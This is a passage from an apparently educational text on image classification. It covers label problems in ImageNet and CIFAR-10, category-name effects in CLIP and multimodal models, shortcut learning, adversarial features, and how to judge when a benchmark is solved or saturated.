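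Training places the boundary according to the labels. If 60% of people call a dog large but only 45% say that it breaks a rule against large dogs, its photograph falls inside the category in the training set with descriptive labels and outside it in the one with normative labels. The test favours the normative labels because it treats them as the correct answers, and someone who only wanted to find photographs of large dogs would do better with the descriptive ones. All the labellers came from Mechanical Turk, so the size of the gap may differ for judges or school inspectors.

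### Slips, ambiguous images and overlapping categories

Researchers often describe any doubtful label as "label noise". The term covers at least three problems: slips by labellers, ambiguous images and overlapping categories. These problems need different remedies.

A slip is a label that the category's definition clearly rules out. WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, and ImageNet has a separate category for tigers. But *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports many tigers among the "tiger cat" images in both the training and validation sets. OpenCLIP, a model that classifies images by category name, assigned 23.8% of the "tiger cat" training images to "tiger", which the paper takes as an estimate of the true share. More careful checking would remove these images. Such slips are systematic, however. The words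 "tiger cat" probably bring up tigers in any image search, so the errors all extend the category towards tigers.

Careful people disagree about ambiguous images because the photograph doesn't show enough to decide the category. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 human votes on each CIFAR-10 test image. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, keeps the whole distribution of votes instead of only the winning label. To train on it, a programmer replaces the single label in the cross-entropy loss with the share of people who chose each category. If 35 of 50 people see a cat and 15 see a dog, the image stops changing the weights once the classifier's probabilities match those shares. With the single label "cat", training would keep raising the cat score relative to the dog score. Peterson and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers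 did not develop human-like uncertainty on their own, and that training on the distributions closed this gap. It also improved performance on images increasingly unlike the training set and made the classifiers more resistant to adversarial changes.

Voters can also disagree because they lack the knowledge to identify what an image shows. When an expert relabelled ImageNet's "mink" validation images for Kisel and colleagues, 30% remained ambiguous because the animal was too far away or its characteristic features were hidden. Most people would also be unsure about many of the other images, because they do not know how a mink differs from a polecat.

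When two categories overlap, even an expert labeller with a sharp photograph can't always choose one correct label. WordNet defines a laptop as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer". By these definitions every laptop is also a notebook, and people now use the two words interchangeably. Tsipras and colleagues found that the labelling workers had also received overlapping Wikipedia links for the two. OpenCLIP classified 35.8% of the "laptop" training images as "laptop" and 44.6% as "notebook". The dataset's makers would have to merge the categories or change the scoring rule to accept either answer, because better labels cannot remove the overlap.

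Categories can overlap even though none lies above another in WordNet's hierarchy. An African elephant is also a "tusker", a bathtub is also a "tub", and a photograph of a sports car nearly always shows a "car wheel". Kisel and colleagues listed 151 problematic categories in 48 groups, including some that only tend to appear together, such as a microphone and a stage. OpenCLIP's accuracy on the validation images was 73.5% for the 151 categories and 86.6% for the rest.

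What a classifier learns about two overlapping categories depends on which pictures the image search for each category happened to return. Tsipras and colleagues found some pairs that workers could not tell apart but classifiers could, probably because the two searches had returned different kinds of pictures. For other pairs, none of the classifiers did much better than chance. Sometimes the images don't match the category's definition at all. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, but ImageNet's "sunglass" images show sunglasses, which also have their own category, so a classifier trained on them learns nothing about the lens.

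The weasel family combines all these problems. The expert found that 44% of the validation images labelled "weasel" were correct, as were 68% of those labelled "mink", 32% of those labelled "polecat" and one of the 50 labelled "black-footed ferret". Another 40 of those 50 show domestic ferrets. WordNet lists "ferret" as a synonym for the black-footed ferret, and ImageNet's makers used synonyms as search queries, so that query probably returned pets. Domestic ferrets also make up 40% of the "polecat" images. They descend from the European polecat and can interbreed with it, and even experts may have difficulty telling the two apart. The definition of "weasel" is broad enough to include the other three categories.

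### The same label on different kinds of images

ImageNet's makers collected the validation images up to three years after the training images. They used the same procedure, but for some categories it produced different pictures. Most training images labelled "canoe" show canoes, but many show kayaks or other boats. In the validation set, according to Kisel and colleagues, all 50 "canoe" images show kayaks. ImageNet has no "kayak" category, so the expected answer for these images is "canoe", and a classifier can score perfectly on them without identifying any canoes.

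Of the 50 "planetarium" validation images, 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. That building also appears many times in the training set, but alongside a much wider range of planetariums. Anyone could collect a more representative set for such categories, but scores on it would not be comparable with those published since 2012.

### Category names in place of labels

Some classifiers need no labelled examples of the categories they are tested on. The best-known are the CLIP models, which learn from images with captions. As *CHiLS* (2023) explains, CLIP turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained to predict which caption belongs to which image by comparing their embeddings. To classify an image, a user supplies a list of category names, and the program puts each name into a phrase such as "A photo of a whippet". It then computes an embedding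 for each phrase and returns the category whose embedding is most similar to the image's. *CLIP-Lite* (2021), which presents a related model, uses a softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities, as an ordinary classifier does.

If v(x) is the embedding of the image x and t_k is the embedding of the name of category k, the score and the boundary between categories i and j are

s_k(x) = v(x) · t_k

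B_ij = { x : v(x) · (t_i − t_j) = 0 }

where the dot stands for multiplying corresponding numbers and adding up the results. The embedding of the name takes the place of the last-layer weights that an ordinary network learns from labelled images, and its position depends on how people used the words in captions. Changing the name therefore moves the boundary, although the images and the model stay the same.

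*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which introduced CLIP, observes that most datasets treat category names as an afterthought. ImageNet, for instance, has separate categories for construction cranes and the birds, and the word "crane" fits both. Putting the names into suitable phrases and combining the results of several wordings raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by almost 5%.

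Individual categories can change much more. Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP on the validation images using different category names. The first two rows of the table compare the WordNet name with one from a list that CLIP's developers made. The other rows compare the name from that list with the researchers' own modified version.

| Earlier name | Accuracy | Later name | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
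| sorrel | 0% | common sorrel horse | 98% |
| notebook, notebook computer | 16% | notebook computer | 66% |
| canoe | 48% | kayak | 100% |
| coffeemaker | 48% | coffeepot | 84% |
| espresso machine | 50% | espresso machine | 72% |

Outside ImageNet, "sorrel" usually means a plant, but the images show reddish-brown horses. Accuracy on espresso machines improved without a new name for that category, presumably because the classifier assigned fewer of their images to "coffeepot" than it had to "coffeemaker". These are some of the largest gains, and the researchers chose the new names by trial and error. Trying names until the score rises fits the classifier to the validation labels, much as training fits its weights. For example, "kayak" works better than "canoe" only because of the pictures in the validation set.

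### One model with three scores

Multimodal large language models, which accept images as well as text, answer in their own words, so a researcher also has to decide which category each answer stands for. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared ways of doing this on 31,250 validation images from 625 categories. They left out most wild animals, which take expert knowledge to label, and counted listed pairs such as laptop and notebook as the same category.

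On the original labels, the open model LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.40%, 52.66% or 62.00%, depending on how the researchers prompted it and matched its answers to categories. For the lowest score, they gave the model all 1,000 category names, told it to choose one, and marked as wrong the 26.8% of answers that were not on the list. For the middle score, they kept the same answers but used a text encoder's embeddings to replace each one that was not on the list with the nearest category name. For the highest score, they gave the model no list, asked for the most specific name of the main object, and matched that name to the nearest category in the same way.

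The effect was not the same for every model.

| Model | List, exact match | List, nearest name | Free answer, nearest name |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.40% | 52.66% | 62.00% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.14% | 64.31% | 59.23% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.86% | 66.74% | 68.74% |
| GPT-4o | 75.40% | 76.40% | 70.92% |

InternVL3.5 ranked second of the four models with exact matching and last with free answers. It almost always answered with a name from the list, so matching its answers to the nearest name made little difference to its score. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may follow a long list more reliably.

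Exact matching tests both whether a model recognises the object and whether it keeps to the 1,000 prescribed names. About 36% of LLaVA-OneVision's answers from outside the list consisted of words from a listed name, and another 2.6% were names from a different list, made by CLIP's developers. Matching each answer to the nearest listed name recovers many of these answers, but the result depends on the text encoder. With a different encoder and no phrase around the category names, LLaVA-OneVision's score for free-form answers fell from 62.00% to 55.72%.

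Other details of the procedure mattered as much. On a sample of 625 images, one per category, LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.56% when it chose a name from the full list, but 7.68% when it had to give the category's number. When it received ten images at a time, its accuracy with names fell to 27.20%. Many researchers use multiple-choice questions instead. With four options, the model scored 99.28% on the same images when the wrong options were drawn at random, but 79.93% when they were categories that another classifier tended to confuse with the right one.

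## Cues that fit the labels but are not the category

A label applies to a whole image and does not mark the pixels that show the object. Photographs labelled "cow" usually contain grass as well, and if grass is rare in the other photographs, it predicts the label. Grass is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the data at hand but does not belong to the category. Test images collected the same way as the training images usually contain the same cues, so a classifier that relies on a shortcut can score well on the test and fail elsewhere.

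### Why training favours an easy background

Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of cows and 100 of camels.

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 95 | 5 |
| Camels | 5 | 95 |

A classifier that answers "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand is right on 190 of the 200 images, or 95%, even though it does not use the animal. It would get every cow wrong in a place where all the cows stand on sand.

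A classifier that recognised the animals could get all 200 images right, but training may lead it to use the background instead, because the background alone is enough to remove most of the loss. Suppose that the background, a large patch of one colour, is easier to learn than the shape of the animal. Before training, the classifier gives each name a probability of about 0.5, for an average cross-entropy loss of 0.693. Using the background alone, it can reduce this loss by at most 71%, to 0.199, by giving "cow" a probability of 0.95 on grass and 0.05 on sand.

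The remaining loss pushes the classifier only weakly towards learning the shape. The slope of the loss with respect to the labelled category's score has a size of 1 minus that category's probability. It starts at 0.5 for every image, so if the shape is equally clear in all 200, they push the weights towards using it with a combined strength of 100. Once the classifier uses the background, the slope is 0.05 for each of the 190 typical images and 0.95 for each of the ten exceptions, so the combined push falls to 9.5 + 9.5, or 19. Half of it comes from the ten exceptions, which a large network can memorise one by one, just as the networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted random labels. Larger weights on the background can then bring the loss on the other 190 close to zero.

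Li, Kumar and Pathak observed this decline in a classifier of online comments (*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, 2025). The slopes for comments that fitted the shortcut quickly shrank to almost nothing, while those for the exceptions started high and shrank later.

### Animals at unfamiliar sites

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. For cows in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For cows by the sea, its five highest-scoring labels included "beach" and "water" but not "cow", and the closest label was "mammal".

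Three photographs can only illustrate the problem, so the researchers measured it with camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when triggered by heat or movement. Each camera records nearly the same background every time, and no photographer chooses the scene. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest, in 15 animal categories. The researchers trained a convolutional network on images from ten sites, then tested it on images taken at those sites on other days and on images from nine new sites in the same region. The table shows the share of test images the network got wrong.

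| Input | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |

The mix of species was similar in both test sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. Training on more images from the same sites helped little. Accuracy on cropped animals at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the available training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

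Cropping removed most of the background and more than halved the error rates, but the network still made more than twice as many errors at new sites as at familiar ones. The scenery is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the gap. Lighting and camera angle also change from site to site, and even a tight crop contains some background. The experiment measures the effect of a distribution shift, a difference between the images used to train or test a classifier and those it is later used on. Reliance on shortcuts is one reason such a shift can lower accuracy.

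### Objects on exchanged backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, edited photographs to separate the effect of the background from that of the object. They grouped ImageNet categories into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird, vehicle and fish, with 450 test images each. A program cut out the object in each image and pasted it onto another background. In one test set the new background came from an image of the same category, and in another it came from an image of a random category. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges in both sets, so the difference in accuracy between them measures how much the classifier depends on a background that matches the object.

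The table compares two ResNet-50 networks. One learned the nine broad categories directly, and the other learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which the researchers then grouped into the same nine. Random guessing would score 11%.

| Test images | Trained on nine categories | Trained on 1,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on background of same category | 89.9% | 82.3% |
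| Object on background of random category | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

A random background lowered the first network's accuracy by 14.3 percentage points and the second's by 6.0. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. In separate tests, training on finer categories narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images hardly narrowed it.

The researchers also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one that made the classifier answer with the background's category instead of the object's. One picture from the insect category did this to about half of the objects that were not insects. With random backgrounds instead of these worst cases, the classifier was right about the original image but wrong about the same object on a new background for about 35% of the ordinary test images,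 though the pasting itself probably caused some of those errors.

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they tended to lose less accuracy when the background didn't match the object. Using the background isn't always a fault, since Xiao and colleagues point out that people use it too and that it may be necessary when the object is blurred.

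### X-rays that reveal the hospital

The hospital an X-ray came from can be a shortcut, just as visible scenery can. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays, drawing on 158,323 images from three American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could tell which of these two institutions an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time.

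The researchers measured performance by the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone scored 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from them but only 0.815 on X-rays from the third institution, in Indiana. A cue that identifies the hospital can't help tell apart patients within a single hospital, because it is the same for all of them.

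Zech and colleagues then chose training sets in which pneumonia was either equally common at Mount Sinai and the NIH or ten times as common at one of them. The tenfold difference improved the score on X-rays from those two institutions but not on those from Indiana. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop in Indiana alone, which could also have come from different equipment or patients.

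### Shape against texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify objects by shape or by texture. They used a program to repaint photographs so that, for example, a cat's outline was filled with elephant skin. Among answers that named either the shape's category or the texture's, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet chose it about 22% of the time. When the researchers trained the network on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, it chose the shape about 81% of the time.

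In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the interpretation. They object to making two cues compete within one image, because a network that usually follows texture in such images may still depend heavily on shape in ordinary ones. They therefore suppressed shape, texture or colour separately and compared how well people and networks performed without each one. In these tests, convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts, and newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance considerably.

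The two results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. A network that uses the shape of an ear or part of an outline may still ignore how the parts fit together, and would then give many of the answers that Geirhos and colleagues recorded. But "biased towards texture" is too general a description, because Burgert and colleagues also found that which cues models rely on depends on the field. Models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, medical models on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

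Texture is also a doubtful example of a shortcut. Wrinkled grey skin is part of an elephant, unlike the grass around a cow, and someone who identifies an elephant from a close-up of its skin has not made a mistake.

### Cues that people cannot see

It's even harder to say what belongs to a category when people cannot perceive the cue. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues studied such cues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), which is about the tiny changes, described earlier, that push an image across a network's boundary without changing how it looks to a person.

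Suppose there are two categories with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and let f(x) be a feature, a number computed from the image x and scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E means the average over images from the source. In other words, the feature tends to be positive for one category and negative for the other. It is robustly useful if it stays useful when someone makes the most harmful small change δ to every image:

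E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second. It predicts the label on unaltered images, including new test images, but a change too small for people to notice can make it predict the wrong label.

To show that networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered every CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network would assign it to a different category, then relabelled it with that category. To a person, the new labels looked wrong, with obvious dogs labelled as something else. In a stricter version, every image received the label of the category after its own on a fixed list, so the features people could see always went with the wrong label. A new network trained only on these images still gave 43.7% of the ordinary test images their true labels, compared with 10% for guessing. The network must have learned features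 from the small alterations that also occur in unaltered photographs of each category.

Researchers disagree about whether using such cues is an error. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the network does what its training rewards, since the cues predict the labels and no labelled example excluded them. On their view, using only what people can see is a further requirement that somebody has to build into the training. Preetum Nakkiran replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that some small changes fool a network without containing useful information about the category. He constructed such changes and found that training on them did not produce a network that could classify ordinary images. Both results can be true, since a network may use predictive cues that people cannot see and also have flaws that carry no information about the category.

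The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) proposed a third possibility in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, which is that some of these patterns may be artefacts of how networks process images. On his account, researchers need to know where an artefact comes from before they decide whether to discard it or use it.

Whether a classifier should use such cues depends on what it is for. If all future images come from the same source and nobody tampers with them, a classifier that ignores a useful cue only loses accuracy. Relying on that cue becomes a weakness if the images may come from a different camera, or from someone who wants to deceive the classifier. The altered images in adversarial training rule out cues that the original labelled images do not. In experiments by Paiton and colleagues, they also lowered accuracy on unaltered images,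 which fits the claim that some of the excluded cues were useful.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

When several cues predict the labels, a test score does not show which of them a classifier uses. Suppose a test set has 200 images of cows and camels, and all but ten show a cow on grass or a camel on sand. One classifier uses only the background and gets those ten wrong. Another uses the animal's shape and gets ten blurred images wrong, with blur equally common on grass and sand. Both score 95%. If every cow were on sand and every camel on grass, the first would score 0% and the second would still score about 95%.

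Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many classifiers that do equally well on test images from the training source but behave differently on other images. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random choices made in training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on the ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied many times more on pixelated versions. They found a similar pattern in networks that grade eye disease from photographs of the retina. Those networks' results diverged on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training set.

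Xiao and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks whose accuracy on original images differed by only 0.1 percentage points. When the backgrounds changed, one network lost more than twice as much accuracy as the other. The two networks were trained with different labels, whereas D'Amour and colleagues obtained different behaviour without changing the images or the labels.

Li and colleagues studied an artificial case in which each example had one core feature that was enough to classify it perfectly, one shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and more than a thousand noise features. Two linear methods reached similar accuracy on new examples from the same source. Linear discriminant analysis gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 training examples. Logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy loss, relied substantially on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples.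 It did much worse than linear discriminant analysis on examples where the shortcut was misleading.

### More varied examples

The most direct remedy is to collect images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Adding 90 photographs of cows on sand and 90 of camels on grass would give each animal 95 pictures on each background, and the background alone would predict the animal no better than guessing.

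Xiao and colleagues got a similar result by training a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. On test images of the same kind, it was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than the network trained on the original photographs. Its accuracy was only about 15% when it was shown backgrounds alone, but it was also less accurate on the original photographs, where the background is a useful cue.

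Training images have to vary in the cue that will change, and a larger dataset does not automatically provide that variety. In the camera-trap experiment, more pictures from the same sites barely helped, and increasing the number of training sites from two to ten left performance at new sites about the same. The researchers expected far more sites to narrow the gap.

A year later, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed using a general detector to find the animal, then a classifier trained on a smaller set of labelled images to name the species in the new region. The approach relies on the earlier finding that detectors had lost much less accuracy at new sites than classifiers had. But people still have to label pictures from each new region, which may also have species that the original training set lacked.

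### Generative classifiers

A standard classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of the category y given the image x, and can stop learning once one easy cue separates the categories. A generative classifier learns p(x | y) instead, which measures how well the whole image fits what it has learned about the category. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

so it returns the category for which p(x | y) · p(y) is largest. For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Their program adds noise to the image, has the model estimate that noise once for each category name, and chooses the name that gives the smallest error. Such a model has to learn the cow as well as the grass, because both are part of the image.

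The generative classifiers did better than classifiers trained in the ordinary way or with any of three correction methods on all five benchmarks whose test data are shifted from the training data, four of images and one of text. One of the image benchmarks tests whether a classifier can detect cancer in tissue slides from a hospital absent from training. The generative classifier was 90.8% accurate on those slides, compared with 78.3% for ordinary training. Accuracy on slides from the training hospitals also rose, from 95.2% to 98.3%.

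The generative classifier's advantage was not always so clear. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. The generative classifier got 69.4% right on its worst subgroup. A much simpler method, which gave both hair categories equal weight in training, got 68.9% on its worst subgroup and had higher overall accuracy, 94.1% against 91.2%. In the artificial example, the generative classifier did worse than the standard one on both ordinary and shifted tests when the core feature was made less reliable.

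The amount of computation is another obstacle. The diffusion model has to process several noisy copies of an image for every category, so classifying one photograph with a list of 1,000 categories takes thousands of passes through the network. Li and colleagues call the computation currently required impractically high.

### Correcting a classifier after training

Other methods try to remove a shortcut from a classifier that already uses it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five of these methods under deliberately difficult conditions. In eight of the nine tests, the methods had only 800 training images, plus 200 validation images for choosing settings. The shortcut held for 98% of the images in at least one category, which left only eight training and two validation images in each of the rarest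 combinations of category and cue.

One test used tissue slides from two hospitals that stain their samples in different colours. Nearly all the slides with cancer came from one hospital and nearly all the healthy ones from the other. Before correction, the classifier was right on 99.0% of the validation images. On test images with equal numbers of healthy and cancerous slides from each hospital, it was right on 55.3%, where guessing would score 50%.

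Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method, with the best average accuracy across the combinations in six of the nine tests. It alters each image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the category has really changed. If only the colour of the slide has changed, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. This raised accuracy on the balanced tissue slides to 78.7%, but did not improve it in a second version of the tissue test, where the shortcut affected only one category. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. Anyone with such data could train a better classifier directly, so in practice a person would have to judge the altered images.

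The other four methods require the images that contain the shortcut to be identified first. Delzer and Bender tried to identify them automatically by mapping which parts of each image had influenced the classifier, then grouping similar maps. They obtained usable groups in only five of the nine tests, and often had to draw the groups by hand. On some tissue slides, the procedure picked out a black bar across the image instead of the difference in colour.

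Even with correct information about the shortcut, the best corrected classifier was hard to identify. Accuracy on a group of two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one lucky answer could decide which classifier was chosen. In several tests, the classifier with the best validation score did not do best on the larger test set. These methods have worked better in earlier studies with hundreds of examples that break the shortcut, but a dataset with a strong shortcut lacks such examples.

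## What it means to call a classification task solved

A classifier can score as well by relying on the background as by relying on the animal, so a high score does not show that it can tell cows from camels. "Solved" is also ambiguous, because people use it in at least four ways. Some mean that a classifier's score has passed a threshold set in advance, such as 95% accuracy. Others mean that it has matched or beaten people on the same test. Researchers may also call a task solved when the best classifiers all score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them, which is called saturation. An engineer may mean that the classifier is fit for a stated use, such as sorting an animal shelter's photographs by species.

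One can compare a classifier's benchmark score with a threshold, a human score or the scores of other classifiers. Whether the classifier is fit for a particular use also depends on the consequences of its right and wrong answers, which a benchmark does not measure.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a philosophical study of what benchmark scores can show, gives MNIST as an example of a benchmark that people consider essentially "solved". Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on it, misreading about 13 of the 10,000 handwritten test digits. Here "solved" mostly means that MNIST has become too easy for comparing new methods. The score does not establish whether the same programs could read other handwriting, such as a doctor's prescription.

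### Passing a CAPTCHA and sorting photographs

A test for telling cats from dogs shows that a task can be solved in one of the four senses but not in another. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to let people in and keep programs out. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) proposed one that shows 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asks the user to pick out the cats. Petfinder.com, a website that helps shelters find homes for animals, supplied the pool of three million photographs, which shelter workers had already sorted by species. In user studies, people solved the puzzle 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. The designers expected computers to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance of solving it, barring a major advance in machine vision.

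If a program gets each photograph right with probability p, and its errors on different photographs are independent, it gets all 12 right with probability p¹². Tossing a coin for each photograph therefore succeeds once in 4,096 attempts. The designers' figure is lower, so it presumably accounts for extra safeguards they proposed with the puzzle. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, an online library of datasets and models, computer-vision experts in an informal poll thought it would be difficult to get more than 60% of the photographs right without a major advance.

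Golle (2008), in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA*, reached 82.7% accuracy within a year of Asirra's publication by combining support vector machines trained on the images' colours and textures. In September 2013 Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, opened a contest on a subset of Asirra's photographs. After about two weeks, BigDATAwire (2013) reported that the leading entry had reached 96.7%. The winner, Pierre Sermanet, reached 98.9% with a deep-learning library he had written as a doctoral student, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014).

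The table shows what each level of accuracy means for the CAPTCHA and for someone who wants to sort photographs.

| | Accuracy per photograph | Chance of passing a 12-image challenge | Errors when sorting 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50% | 0.02% | 500 |
| Experts' expected limit | 60% | 0.2% | 400 |
| Classifier of 2008 | 82.7% | 10.2% | 173 |
| Contest winner of 2014 | 98.9% | 87.6% | 11 |

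Golle gives a pass rate of 10.3%, and the small difference probably comes from rounding the accuracy. His classifier exceeded the experts' threshold for a solved task by more than 20 percentage points. It was also good enough for an attacker, because a program that passes one challenge in ten needs about ten attempts to get in, and on a site without further safeguards, failed attempts have almost no consequences. But nobody would want to sort photographs with a program that misfiles 173 out of every 1,000, because a person would have to look through all of them again. The contest winner's 11 errors might be acceptable in a family album, but a shelter that advertises its animals online might still want someone to check.

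A classifier did not need to reach human level to defeat the CAPTCHA. The 2008 classifier passed about 10% of challenges, far below the 99.6% that Elson and colleagues report for people. It is harder to say whether the contest winner reached human level. If people had to get all 12 photographs right on a single attempt, their pass rate implies an accuracy of about 99.97% per photograph, well above the winner's 98.9%. But the designers also proposed an algorithm that gives partial credit, and the 99.6% may include that credit. Under a simple rule that allowed one mistake in 12, the contest winner would pass 99.3% of challenges, almost as many as people did.

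The same rule would raise the 2008 classifier's pass rate from 10% to 36%. Golle found that the designers' partial-credit algorithm weakened Asirra considerably and recommended against using it. He also found that their token bucket algorithm, another safeguard, reduced the effect of his attack, and he thought a website could still use Asirra securely with suitable precautions. A given accuracy may therefore be enough to attack one version of the CAPTCHA but not another. Longer challenges would have helped against the 2008 classifier, but each challenge would need more than 200 photographs to keep the 2014 winner's pass rate down to 10%.

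Whether the contest's test set was saturated depends on how the leading classifiers compare with one another, which none of these figures shows. Two weeks into the contest, the two best scores were 96.7% and 85.7%, so the test clearly separated the entries. By then, the CAPTCHA had been vulnerable for more than five years. Reaching the winning level later became routine. Microsoft's *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition* describes a simple classifier that labelled 98.89% of images correctly after less than half an hour of computation, although it was tested on images held out of the contest's training data rather than on the official test set.

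### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish among the best models. The top models' scores must not differ statistically, and they must be close to the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. If the scores meet only the first condition, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. The top models may share a weakness, the test may be too noisy or insensitive, or it may contain faulty items. Better models or a better test could separate the scores again.

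The definition of a solved task does not require a model to match human performance, because human scores are often missing or measured inconsistently. Two models that both outperform people may also still differ clearly from each other.

To measure how close the top scores are, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's score, s₅. A score based on a limited number of test items would vary somewhat if one drew a new set of items from the same source, and the standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For the difference between the two scores, they estimate it as

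SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

where m is the effective number of test items. They then compute

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.37 when they are one standard error apart and to 0.02 when they are two apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

The result depends heavily on m. By default, the study sets m to the square root of n, the actual number of test items, rather than to n itself. Its benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and if m were equal to n, the largest ones would almost never count as saturated.

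Suppose that the best model on a test of 50,000 images scores 91% and the fifth-best scores 90%. By default, the effective number of images is √50,000, or about 224. The standard error is then 2.77 percentage points, so R is 0.36 and the index is 0.88, which counts as high saturation. With all 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.185 percentage points, so R is 5.39 and the index is practically zero.

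The one-point gap amounts to 500 images. The usual statistical standard requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, which is about 180 images for two models at this level. With the default effective size, the gap would have to exceed five percentage points. The default may help in comparing benchmarks of very different sizes, but it is a poor guide to whether two particular models differ on a test as large as ImageNet's. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items instead, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category on the scale from "very low" to "very high".

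Even the standard error for the full test set is probably too large, because the formula assumes the two scores come from separate sets of images. Both models classify the same images, and strong models tend to fail on many of the same ones. If 5% of the images are ones that only one model gets right, the standard error of the difference between the scores is 0.10 points instead of 0.185.

The index also leaves out the second condition for saturation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far to estimate the ceiling, so the best model is always at the estimated ceiling. If the top five models in the example scored between 40% and 41%, the index would be 0.95, higher than for scores between 90% and 91%. They acknowledge that such clustering at a low level is stagnation and does not mean the task is solved.

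A contest in sociology came close to this situation. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, 160 teams used survey data to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, the best score for grades was 0.19. When researchers repeatedly drew new test sets from the evaluation data, a different model came first in more than half of the draws. The test could hardly separate the leading models, yet all of them predicted grades badly.

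A plateau may also mark the best accuracy that any model can reach with the information available. Suppose that labellers split 60 to 40 on a tenth of a benchmark's images, and that each of those images is given one randomly chosen labeller's answer as its label. The best possible classifier would match all the labels on the clear images and, on average, 60% of those on the ambiguous ones, for an expected accuracy of 96%. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a plateau is evidence of such a limit only if researchers have tried sufficiently different models with enough data, and if the data contain the relevant information. They doubted that the data in the sociology contest were good enough, since the survey had 12,942 variables but only 4,242 families and missed some important influences on the children.

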